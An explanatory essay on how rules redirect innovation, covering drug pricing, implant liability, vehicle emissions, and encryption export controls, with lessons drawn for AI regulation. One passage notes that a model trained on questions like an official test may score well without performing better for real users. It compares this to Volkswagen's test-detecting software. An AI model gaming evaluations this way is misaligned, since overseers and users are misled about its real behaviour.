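The council also reports that small molecules lost an extra 4.5 trials a month in the original study and 3.4 in the update. The percentages are the safer comparison, because a 40% fall removes eight trials a month from a group that began with twenty but only four from a group that began with ten. In the update, most of the fall is common to both kinds of drug, and the four-year gap cannot account for that shared part. The Act as a whole might explain it, or the end of the pandemic-era boom in biotechnology funding. Becaris Publishing notes that the researchers acknowledge the update does not establish cause.

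*The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* reports a much larger shift. It covers 619 investments in 161 drug candidates and finds that funding for small molecules fell by 68% after the Act passed. By 2024, large molecules were attracting ten times as much. Funding for small molecules fell further when more of the likely patients were of Medicare age, which is consistent with the Act being the cause. The same test was inconclusive for large molecules. BioCentury's *IRA diverting early-stage investment from Medicare, small molecules* (2025) describes the analysis as industry-funded.

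The paper argues that a general downturn would have hit both kinds of drug alike. This argument holds only if investors had no other reason to change their minds about one kind, such as new science that made biologics more attractive. The penalty also seems too small to explain the fall. Investors who were nearly indifferent between two projects might switch to avoid losing 8% of future sales, but a 68% fall would require most investors to have been nearly indifferent.

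Work without industry funding has mostly measured total investment. The venture capital study cites contrary evidence from Rena Conti, who told a Senate committee in September 2024 that she had found little sign of a meaningful fall in venture investment in new drugs. It also cites the Congressional Budget Office, which expected the Act to reduce the number of new drugs by about two in its first decade, five in the second and eight in the third.

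Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, tested the Act's effect on research spending at large companies. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices, helped fund the study. If the Act discouraged research, companies that earned a larger share of their revenue from Medicare should have cut back more. Instead, companies at the 75th percentile of Medicare dependence raised research spending as a share of revenue by 1.1 percentage points more than companies at the 25th percentile, though the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant when Frank and Graham measured spending in logarithms. Their data stop in December 2024, before any negotiated price took effect, and cover only big firms, nearly all of which the Act affects. They describe the evidence on the mix of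 new drugs as thin.

The two sets of findings are compatible because a company can move money within its research budget without changing the total. Each dollar that moves from small molecules to biologics widens the gap between them by two dollars, so a study of the gap can find a large effect even if total spending stays the same. A real shift is plausible, especially in later trials of approved drugs, but the evidence for it comes from industry-funded work, and newer figures suggest the shift is smaller.

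The gap has outlasted several attempts to remove it. The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in February 2025, would give both kinds 13 years, according to ITIF, a think tank that supports the change. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the health department to propose legislation on the pill penalty (Perry, Barbieri and Fleisher 2025, *Access Deferred Is Access Denied*). In February 2026 biotech investors were still asking Congress to act (Pharma Commerce 2026, *Is the IRA's 'Pill Penalty' Shifting Capital Away from Small Molecule Drug*). In November the agency that runs Medicare wrote the negotiation programme into its regulations (Kansteiner 2026, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*). Only Congress can change the 9 and 13 years, and drug-price reform was stalled there later that month (LaPointe 2026, *Republicans contend with lack of drug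 policy action, despite controlling Congress*).

### Lawsuits that cut off a supply

Legal costs can also shift research without any new statute. In the 1980s Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants, and its FDA-approved products had a good reputation. Then the implants began to fail, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and could afford to pay, in more than 600 lawsuits across 44 states, according to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*. DuPont won them all, but Galasso and Luo report that this took ten years and cost over $40 million. The company's revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

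US courts already protected suppliers of harmless components in most cases, but suppliers learned from the lawsuits that even a successful defence could cost thousands of times what the business earned. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants but continued to supply makers of temporary implants and other devices. In an industry survey, about 60% of polymer suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

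Because suppliers made this distinction themselves, Galasso and Luo could use other medical devices as a comparison group. They left out the implant types involved in the lawsuits. Before 1990, patents for implants and for other devices grew in parallel. Afterwards, implant patents fell about 35% below the level they would have reached on the other devices' trend, and the gap widened over time. Applications to the FDA for new implants fell too. Some of the lost implants might have been dangerous, but the withdrawal also affected makers with safe products and enough money to pay their own damages.

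Congress provided a partial remedy in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers from liability for an implant if they take no part in designing, producing, testing or distributing it. Because suppliers can lose this protection by helping with any of those tasks, the act discourages the people who know the material best from advising on its use.

### Doctors who buy protection

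Fear of lawsuits reduced innovation in implants, but malpractice law increased innovation because the doctors who might be sued were customers for safer equipment. Many American states have capped the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering when a doctor is negligent. Galasso and Luo studied device patents from 1985 to 2005 and found that patenting fell by about 15% in states that introduced such caps. The fall was largest in the specialties where patients sue most often.

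The likely explanation is demand. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have a reason to buy monitors, diagnostic tools and devices that make complicated procedures less risky. When a cap makes lawsuits cheaper, doctors have less reason to buy this equipment and manufacturers have less reason to develop it. The caps had no apparent effect on the most valuable patents, so 15% probably overstates the harm to patients. An earlier study by Viscusi and Moore, which Galasso and Luo review, found that large US manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs did more research from 1980 to 1984, except where those costs were very high. This matches their formula from the previous section, in which liability encourages safer replacements and discourages riskier ones.

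Publicity can create the same demand without liability. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose in brain scans. The hospital had set up the scanner wrongly, and the courts cleared the manufacturers. Patent applications for radiation safety still more than doubled from 2005–09 to 2010–15, relative to those for other radiation imaging technologies. The major manufacturers also revived a method of constructing images that the industry had shelved for decades. It was slow and produced images that radiologists were not used to, but it could cut the dose by up to 80–90%. The established design had led for 30 years, until customers began to care about radiation dose, on which it was weak.

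### What carries over to AI

The direction of a shift is easiest to predict when two products compete for the same money and the rule explicitly distinguishes between them, as the Inflation Reduction Act does. A law that made companies pay for harmful chatbot answers but exempted agents would closely match this case. It might also cause a faster shift, because a drug company that moves from pills to biologics needs different scientists and factories, whereas chatbots and agents can share a model. Moving into robots would be more like moving from pills to biologics.

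The cancer trials suggest that a uniform rule can also favour products that are quick to test. Suppose a law required every AI developer to prove a system safe before release. Testers can check a chatbot's answers in an afternoon, but an agent that manages a company's accounts may need months before its mistakes appear. The law would therefore favour chatbots, the opposite of what critics of chatbot rules fear. Short tests in simulated offices would then serve as surrogate endpoints, and regulators would have to check that good results in the simulation predict good behaviour at work. The patent clock matters less for AI. Budish and colleagues' model implies that changing patent terms does nothing in an industry where firms can keep their profits without patents, and an AI company that waits a year loses sales mainly because a competitor releases something better.

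The implant suppliers resemble companies that sell a general AI model to thousands of smaller firms. If courts let patients sue the model's developer whenever a start-up's medical agent fails, the developer can refuse medical customers, including careful ones. DuPont lost almost nothing by refusing implant makers, but a developer that expects agents to bring in much of its revenue has more to lose. It would be more likely to raise its prices or require proof of insurance, as the polymer suppliers who stayed in the market did.

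## Emissions standards: when a rule measures one harm and not another

Vehicle emissions standards mostly name no technology, whereas the Inflation Reduction Act names the two kinds of medicine it treats differently. The standards set a limit, such as the grams of carbon monoxide a car may emit per mile, and let engineers decide how to meet it. An output-focused AI rule could do the same, for example by capping how often a system gives dangerous medical advice in a standard test. Car regulators have used such limits for more than fifty years. Some led to the invention lawmakers wanted, but others led carmakers to build products that did well on the regulated number and badly on something else.

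### A limit that no engine on sale could meet

The 1970 Clean Air Act required American carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. They also had to cut nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form smog. Congress set these limits according to what it thought healthy air required, and no engine then on sale could meet them. A company that sold cars above the limits risked a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

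Adjusting existing engines could not solve the problem, because changes that reduce some pollutants increase others. Burning fuel with more air and at higher temperatures reduces hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but the heat also makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides.

Detroit's carmakers responded mainly with the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe. Platinum and palladium inside it help turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Because the converter sits after the engine, a company could keep making its existing engines. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the Act, required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974.

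Honda, then a minor carmaker, changed the combustion itself. Its CVCC engine lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture in a side chamber, and the flame spread into a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. The extra air burned most of the carbon monoxide, and the slower, cooler flame produced less nitrogen oxide. In EPA tests in 1972, the engine met the 1975 limits without a converter, while larger companies were telling the agency that nobody could.

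The deadlines still slipped. In 1972 the EPA refused to give carmakers an extra year, but a federal appeals court sent the decision back. In 1973 the agency granted the delay and set weaker interim limits, with stricter ones in California. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon target to 1980 and the carbon monoxide target to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide target from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. American cars did not have to reach 0.4 until the mid-1990s.

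Converters won even though, in 1973, a National Academy of Sciences committee had rated Honda's type of engine better on cost, fuel economy and durability. General Motors, the largest carmaker, fitted them to most of its 1975 cars. Because the converters cleaned the exhaust, its engineers could tune engines for fuel economy again. Then the nitrogen oxide limit tightened, and suppliers developed a three-way converter that treats all three pollutants at once. It works only when the engine takes in almost exactly as much air as the fuel needs to burn. A lean engine like Honda's leaves spare oxygen in the exhaust, which stops the converter from breaking down nitrogen oxides. By the 1980s, Honda was fitting converters too.

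So the rule worked, several years late, by cleaning up the petrol engine instead of replacing it. A limit on harmful chatbot answers would probably have a similar effect at first. The cheapest way to comply is to put a filter between the model and the user, which lets a developer keep the model it has already paid for.

The converter also affected two pollutants that the limits did not cover. In 1975 the EPA postponed a deadline partly because converters gave off sulphuric acid mist, although later roadside measurements found much less of it than the agency had feared. The unleaded petrol that converters required helped remove lead from city air. Side effects that a rule does not measure can therefore be good or bad, and regulators may have to act before they know which.

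### Did anything move carmakers away from the petrol engine?

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested whether expensive fuel steers invention toward cleaner vehicles. They followed 3,412 patent holders from 1986 to 2005 and counted only inventions filed at the European, Japanese and American patent offices, which screens out most trivial ones. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty.

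Everyone in one country pays roughly the same for fuel, so comparing years would mix up the effect of fuel prices with everything else that changed. But carmakers depend on different countries, whose fuel taxes differ, so the researchers gave each company its own fuel price, weighted by where it had sought patents before 1986. For a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Japan, the American price would count for two-thirds and the Japanese price for one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. They then compared each company with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

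A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Higher electricity prices had the opposite association, though the estimate was less precise. This makes growing concern about the climate a less likely explanation, because such concern would probably have raised both prices and produced the same association for each. Fuel prices had no clear effect on patents for making ordinary engines more efficient.

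A company with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents filed about 5.6% more new dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. Companies also filed more clean patents if their inventors worked in countries where other companies had many.

In 2005 the industry filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. By the study's main estimates, a 40% rise in fuel prices would bring the two yearly counts level, at about 83 each, but the accumulated stock of clean knowledge would still be far behind. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the clean stock caught up by 2020 with the 40% rise, but not until after 2030 with a 10% rise. The working-paper version, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012), also reports the simulation with every company's past patents frozen at their 2005 level. The gap was then narrower when prices stayed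 the same, but the 40% rise achieved much less. Path dependence therefore helps the leading technology keep its lead when the price rise is small, but increases the effect of a large rise.

The study separately measured how strictly countries limited tailpipe pollutants, on a scale from 0 to 5, and found no detectable association with clean or dirty patents. This fits the story of the converter, but it is weak evidence because a one-point increase in strictness could go with anything from a quarter fewer clean patents to a third more.

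The fuel price result is more robust, though its strength varies between versions of the analysis. When the researchers used fuel taxes alone, a 10% rise was associated with 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. With one of the three statistical methods they tried, they found no clear effect on clean patents, though they doubt that the method's assumptions suit their data. Patents record inventions, which may differ from what companies sell.

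### A carbon price and fixes that already existed

The European Union's carbon market began in 2005. It makes power stations and factories hand over one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and lets them trade permits. It covers only large plants, such as steelworks that can make more than 2.5 tonnes an hour. Two similar companies can therefore face different rules if one owns a plant slightly over the threshold.

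Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this to estimate the market's effect on invention. Regulated companies filed 2,189 low-carbon patents from 2005 to 2009, up 125% from the previous five years, while the number from other companies rose 65%. The market may not fully explain that difference, because regulated companies were already unusual before it opened. They made up about one company in 5,500 but had filed about one in twelve low-carbon patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre therefore matched 3,428 of them with unregulated companies in the same country and industry that had similar sales and patent records.

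The market raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2% among the matched companies and by 9.1% across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated companies in the data. The latter is about 180 extra patents over five years, out of some 22,000 low-carbon patents from all companies. The market explains only about 2% of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that it reduced other kinds of invention, and no compelling evidence that it changed patenting among 12,000 likely suppliers and customers.

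One reason for the small total was the permit price, which averaged around €10 a tonne and was near zero for much of the period. Power companies also found it easier to comply by running their gas plants more and their coal plants less, which cut emissions without any new technology. Similarly, when a permit market for sulphur dioxide replaced older rules in the United States in 1995, power stations made more than half of their early cuts by buying coal with less sulphur in it, and patents on sulphur control fell steeply. A modest charge on one kind of AI system might likewise change how firms use their existing products long before it changes what they invent.

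### How Europe came to drive diesels

In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and binding limits followed. A diesel engine uses less fuel than a petrol engine, so selling more diesels was a quick way to lower the average. Most European governments also taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Diesel's share of new cars in Europe rose from under 10% in 1980 to about half in 2005.

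The climate benefit of diesel was smaller than the fuel saving, because a litre of diesel contains more carbon than a litre of petrol. If a petrol car uses 6.5 litres per 100 km and a similar diesel uses 5, the diesel burns 23% less fuel but emits only about 12% less carbon dioxide, roughly 132 grams per kilometre compared with 150.

Diesels also emit more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Like Honda's engine, they run lean, so a three-way converter can't remove these gases. European rules limited nitrogen oxides but allowed diesels to emit more than petrol cars.

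| Standard (first year for new models) | Petrol limit, g/km | Diesel limit, g/km |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 (2000) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Euro 4 (2005) | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Euro 5 (2009) | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Euro 6 (2014) | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The United States held gasoline and diesel cars to the same emissions limit, which was well below the European limits for diesel, and few Americans bought diesel cars.

Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2018), in *Fuel taxation, emissions policy, and competitive advantage*, estimated what European buyers would have chosen under policies that did not favour diesel. They found that many would have switched to imported petrol cars, since European companies made most of the diesels. According to the accepted version, the policies helped European carmakers as much as an import tariff of two to three times the official rate, which was about 10%. The 2015 draft, Miravete, Moral Rincón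 and Thurk (2015), *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage*, attributed the spread of diesel to emissions policy and not to fuel taxes, whereas the 2018 paper lists both as favouring it. How much of the boom each policy caused is therefore uncertain, and part of it came from drivers who liked diesels. Both versions find that the policies helped domestic companies. This may also help explain why the looser diesel limits lasted, since the companies that gained from them had good reason to defend them.

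Diesel cars also often emitted far more on the road than the limits allowed. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment and found that two Volkswagen models emitted many times the American limit. They published the results in 2014. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that recognised the official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Diesels from many other makers exceeded the European limits several times over in ordinary driving. Some of that gap arose without cheating, because the European laboratory test used gentle acceleration and low speeds, and engineers could tune a car to suit it.

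For a rough comparison of the two cars above, suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does €100 of damage and a tonne of nitrogen oxides does €10,000 (both invented round numbers). Choosing the diesel saves 18 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, which avoids 0.18 cents of damage. At the Euro 5 limits it adds 0.12 grams of nitrogen oxides, which do 0.12 cents of damage, so the diesel is slightly better for society. If it emits 0.6 grams on the road, the extra nitrogen oxides do 0.54 cents of damage, three times what the carbon dioxide savings are worth. In that case, a government relying on the test would encourage diesel even though petrol was better for society.

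The European Union began testing new models on the road in 2017, and several German cities banned older diesels from some streets. Diesel's share of new cars in the EU fell from about half in 2015 to about 12% in 2024. For a few years the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars rose, partly because buyers moved back to petrol and partly because they bought more SUVs.

Diesel may have done further harm that none of these estimates includes. Hémous (2024), in *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, warns that intermediate technologies can backfire. The lecture's example is American shale gas, which pollutes less than coal but was cheap enough to draw research away from renewable energy. European carmakers' work on diesel may have delayed their work on electric cars in the same way.

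### Heavier cars with easier targets

Under Japan's fuel economy rules, a carmaker can also sometimes meet the target by making a car heavier, because the targets loosen in steps as weight increases. Suppose cars under 1,500 kg must travel 14 km on a litre of fuel, while cars from 1,500 to 1,750 kg need only 12 (invented figures). A 1,480 kg car that manages 13 km fails. If its maker adds 20 kg of equipment, the car uses a little more fuel and passes.

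Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested whether companies made Japanese cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets, which loosened in steps as weight rose. Without the rule, the number of models should change smoothly with weight. If companies are adding weight to reach an easier target, models will cluster just above each step, and the size of the cluster shows how strong the response is. Ito and Sallee found large distortions. The extra weight raises fuel use, which the rule exists to reduce, and makes accidents more harmful, as they noted in a 2014 draft.

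Regulators have reasons to use weight-based targets. A single target for all cars is hardest on companies that specialise in large ones, and the researchers found that it costs more to meet. But if companies that beat a single target can sell credits to those that miss it, the weight-based target costs about twice as much as the single one. The credits lower the cost without rewarding anyone for adding weight.

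This kind of avoidance requires only a rule whose strictness depends on something the company can change cheaply, not a new technology or a shift between technologies. The confirmation button that could take a product outside a legal definition of an agent would be another such change.

### When a standard sends firms the wrong way

A standard is most likely to misdirect technology when it omits a harm or limits it only loosely, as with nitrogen oxides from European diesels. It does so only if the replacement is also worse on that harm than the product it displaces. The 1987 Montreal Protocol made countries phase out CFCs, refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer. Hémous cites a comparison of research on CFC substitutes and on similar chemicals as evidence that policy redirects invention. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, which the original treaty did not cover. But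 most of the CFCs they replaced trapped more heat, so the switch still helped the climate. Countries agreed in 2016 to cut the substitutes too.

The replacement must also appeal to buyers, as well as score well under the rule. European companies already knew how to make diesels and drivers liked them, so a small advantage in the rules was enough to sell many more. Electric cars scored even better on exhaust emissions, but in the 1990s they were expensive and had a short range, so the same rules did little for them. In *Regulation and Innovation*, a review of research for Britain's innovation agency, Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that firms tend to respond to broad rules by inventing ways to comply, and to narrow rules by inventing ways around them.

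Weak checks make the other problems worse because the regulator keeps rewarding the replacement after it has begun to do damage. Companies knew in advance the conditions of the laboratory test that failed to reveal diesel's emissions. AI developers could also get misleading test results, even without writing any cheating software. If a company trains a model on questions like those in the official test, the model may do well on the test and no better with real users. Volkswagen's case suggests letting outsiders measure the product in ordinary use, a remedy that applies fairly directly to AI.

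A law that tested only chat answers would miss other harms, as the carbon dioxide targets did. An agent that writes little and acts a lot would score well no matter what it did with a user's bank account.

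## Encryption export rules: when firms design to fit a legal definition

In the 1990s, American software companies could avoid strict export licensing by weakening the encryption in their products, much as Japanese carmakers could qualify for an easier fuel-economy target by adding weight. The rules depended on the length of the encryption key, which engineers could easily change. The rules also affected what companies sold at home, and many web servers still accepted the weakened keys in 2015.

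### Key length and the munitions list

Encryption makes a message unreadable without a key, a string of bits (zeros and ones) that an algorithm combines with the message. If the algorithm is sound, an eavesdropper's best option is to try every key, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken more than 5,000 years. But each doubling of computer speed cancels out one bit, so if the law sets a fixed limit on key length, the protection it allows weakens over time.

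For decades after the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were armies and governments, so the United States classed it as a munition, alongside weapons. The State Department had to approve each export of a munition to a named customer, which could take weeks or months. The Commerce Department ran a looser system for "dual-use" goods, such as civilian aircraft that armies also fly. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely determined which list an encryption product belonged on. According to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, most of the detailed criteria were classified, so companies had to infer them from earlier approvals and refusals.

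Banks and software companies came to need encryption too, and officials struggled to tell civilian systems from military ones. As Diffie and Landau point out, a system that can protect a billion-dollar transfer can also protect a top-secret message. Officials therefore sorted products by strength. In January 1992 the State Department proposed moving mass-market software to the Commerce list because it thought the products were already too widespread to control, but the Defense Department refused. As a compromise, the government introduced a fast review that July for software that used one of two approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. The review also covered RSA with keys of up to 512 bits, since RSA needs much longer keys to give the same strength. RSA is a public-key algorithm, which uses a public key and a matching private key so that strangers can communicate securely without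 first agreeing on a secret. Encryption within these limits became known as export-grade.

### Weak abroad, and often weak at home

Some companies made two versions of the same product. According to McLellan's *RSA Down Under* (1999), Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys abroad and keys of up to 128 bits in the United States, but the two versions were otherwise identical. McLellan was a consultant to the parent company of RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA algorithm.

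Other companies sold the weak version everywhere, so the export rules weakened Americans' protection too. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that encryption works best when engineers build it in from the start. A second version costs money, has to work smoothly with the first, and shows foreign customers that they are getting an inferior product. Suppose strong encryption costs $10 million to develop (an invented figure) and a company has five million customers, half of them abroad. The cost per customer is $2 if the company can sell the strong version to all of them, but $4 if it can sell it only at home, and few customers at the time would have paid much extra for security. Industry representatives also told GAO that they were reluctant to develop encryption products they might not be able to export.

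The size of the lost business is uncertain. A software trade association estimated that by 1997 American companies could be earning $3 billion to $6 billion a year abroad from software with encryption, but GAO said nobody could quantify how much the controls reduced sales. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) warned that lifting the controls would not by itself guarantee foreign markets.

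### A signature standard that could not encrypt

The Digital Signature Algorithm looks at first like another product designed to fit the export rules. A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. RSA can both sign and encrypt, but the Digital Signature Algorithm, which the government proposed as a federal standard in 1991, can only sign. This put it under the more lenient rules of the Commerce Department, which handled encryption that served purposes other than privacy, such as checking passwords.

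The government's announcement of the standard offers some support for this reading. *A Proposed Federal Information Processing Standard for Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (1991), published by the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "the ease of export from the U.S." among the factors the agency considered, but it also lists security, patents, efficiency, and the effect on national security and law enforcement.

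Other records suggest that the last of these factors mattered most. NIST asked for public-key algorithms in 1982 but dropped the project at the NSA's request. When NIST tried again in 1989, its staff preferred RSA because it could both sign and encrypt. The NSA excluded RSA and supplied its own algorithm. GAO reports that the proposed standard left out privacy "because of NSA and FBI concerns". *New NIST/NSA Revelations* (1993) quotes an October 1990 memo in which NIST staff wrote of what would happen "if we ever get our NSA problem settled". The statement is by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the campaign group that sued for the documents.

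NIST gave a different account. One of its officials said that the agency had made the final choice itself and had wanted a technique that did signatures "and nothing else" very well. The NSA objected that the released memos, which were heavily censored at its insistence, did not show discussions in which managers at both agencies had agreed. *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard*, a 1994 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports both statements. It also records that NIST wanted a royalty-free standard, which RSA's patents would have prevented. Patents help explain why NIST rejected RSA, but they explain the missing encryption less well, because the ElGamal method, on which the NSA based its algorithm, can encrypt as well as sign. The choice also led to patent disputes, which helped delay the final standard until May 1994.

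Export rules probably did not cause the algorithm's limits, although ease of export may have been one reason for choosing it. Both followed from the government's wish to slow the spread of encryption, and the agency that designed the algorithm also helped decide which products companies could export. IBM, Apple, Microsoft and others had already licensed RSA, and negative comments on the proposed standard outnumbered endorsements by 90 to 13. The standard influenced what federal agencies used, but RSA remained the industry's usual choice.

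### Strong encryption from Brisbane

In 1995 two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, published SSLeay, a free code library for SSL, Netscape's system for protecting web connections. RSA's patent applied only in the United States, so Young could offer full-strength encryption to the rest of the world, while American companies could export only weak encryption.

SSLeay's authors were already in Australia, though people sometimes describe it as work that the export rules drove out of the United States. *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ* (Hudson and Young, 1998) says that Hudson first suggested the project and Young wrote the code from scratch using public documents, and it does not mention export rules as a motive. The rules mattered because they left foreign programmers with few good alternatives. Because Netscape was an American company, it removed the encryption from its browser's source code before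 publishing the code in March 1998, and a volunteer group used SSLeay to put encryption back.

OpenSSL, which became one of the standard security libraries of the web, began as a continuation of SSLeay. It was founded in December 1998 because Young and Hudson were leaving their employer to join RSA Data Security and the future of SSLeay was unclear (OpenSSL 2018). Export rules did affect who could take part. McLellan wrote at the time that American law barred Americans from this kind of shared international development.

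RSA Data Security's move to Australia is a clearer case of relocation. In January 1999 it opened a Brisbane office built around Young and Hudson. According to a Wired story quoted in Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach*, the company wanted both to bypass American export rules and to secure the two engineers. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, doubted that the rules were the real reason, since Australia had export controls of its own. He compared the move to leaving Minneapolis for Chicago to escape cold winters. McLellan replied that Australia did not restrict downloads and had licensed the company to sell its new toolkit almost everywhere.

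The way the toolkit was built supports McLellan's view that the rules mattered. The US Commerce Department would accept the toolkit as foreign only if no American technology or staff had gone into it. Young therefore rewrote two of RSA Data Security's own algorithms from documents available worldwide, and the company's engineers compared his code with the original to prove it was different. This work added nothing to what the algorithms could do and was done only to meet the legal definition of a foreign product.

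Foreign competitors also gained. GAO describes a German company that hired a Japanese manufacturer to make a fast encryption chip because American companies could not export one to it. American customers could then buy security products containing the chip.

### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to make its preferred design more attractive. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls, under what the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called a "voluntary program". The chip's secret algorithm, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, which have about 17 million times as many possible values as 56-bit keys. But at the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted with another key known to the government. Two agencies each held part of the information needed to decrypt the copy, and officials with legal authority to listen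 could combine the parts. This arrangement is called key escrow.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), a computer scientist's look back at the chip, describes the munitions rules as pressure on firms to adopt escrow and an exception for escrowed products as the incentive. The president told the attorney general to buy devices with money the Justice Department had seized from criminals. In February 1994, the White House announced procedures for exporting escrowed products to most countries (White House, 1994), while strong encryption without escrow remained hard to export. AT&T agreed to build the chip into its secure telephones.

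Nearly all the comments from companies and individuals opposed the standard. NIST (1994) acknowledged this but thought many commenters had misunderstood or disbelieved the promise that use would be voluntary. NIST recommended the standard anyway, and the Secretary of Commerce approved it. Diffie and Landau report that the standard "found few takers".

The model in which a firm compares profits after legal costs helps explain the chip's failure. The government lowered the legal cost of one design, but the feature that qualified it also made it less valuable to customers. Foreign buyers, the intended market for the export exception, had the least reason to want a telephone that American officials could listen to. The chip also depended on special hardware and a secret algorithm, the two reasons NIST itself had rejected the technique in 1990.

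The NSA had already failed with a similar plan. In 1985 it announced that after 1987 it would stop endorsing new products based on DES, the 56-bit federal standard. It wanted companies to adopt a secret algorithm under its control, and offered to help chip makers develop replacements that would fit the same sockets, but none expressed interest. About 20 companies already sold products that used DES. Bankers objected that they would have to pay for the change, that the NSA might control their keys, and that they could not use the algorithm internationally.

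Researchers still disagree about what ended key escrow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists public knowledge of cryptography, court challenges, opposition in Congress and companies' fears for their foreign sales, and concludes that earlier work had done little to establish how much each contributed. The government tried again in late 1996 with a two-year policy that let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop products with keys that officials could recover. It dropped that condition before the two years were up.

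### The end of the limits

In late 1996 the president moved most civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. In September 1998 the government allowed freer export of 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more to build or run. New rules in January 2000 largely removed key length as a test. Widely sold products needed a single review, normally within 30 days, while products for governments and large communications networks still faced tighter control.

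Diffie and Landau attribute the change partly to online commerce, which made encryption essential, and partly to open-source software, which programmers around the world could copy and alter. Export rules could not stop a foreign programmer from adding encryption to an operating system whose code was public. MIT Press had also published the code of PGP, an email encryption program, as a printed book in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. The armed forces also favoured reform because they wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the controls discouraged companies from making it secure enough. In 1999, when a bill to loosen the controls was nearing a vote in the House of Representatives, the government promised to change the rules itself.

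### Weak keys in 2015

Export-grade encryption remained in existing software after the limits ended. Web servers and browsers had supported it so that strong American products could communicate with weak exported ones, and many servers still accepted it fifteen years later. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker who controlled a connection force it to use export-grade RSA keys. Logjam, which they announced in May, let an attacker do the same with Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method.

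Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers at risk from FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam.

| Servers that accepted export-grade keys | FREAK, at announcement | FREAK, days later | Logjam, at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites whose certificates browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | – |
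| The million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |

The 36.7% figure reflects fewer separate decisions than sites. Most of these sites belonged to content delivery networks, which host copies of many customers' websites, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*. That helps explain why the share fell so quickly once those companies acted. The NSA's website was also vulnerable to FREAK, LWN reported. Logjam also affected about 15% of one common type of mail server.

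A FREAK attack required a vulnerable server, a vulnerable browser and an attacker in a position to interfere with the connection. David Adrian, who worked on both scans, told Threatpost (2016) that probably nobody had exploited the flaws, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. By then only about 1% of servers still accepted the weak keys that Logjam relied on. The practical harm was probably small, but the episode shows how long a workaround for a temporary rule can remain in software.

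### What the delay was worth

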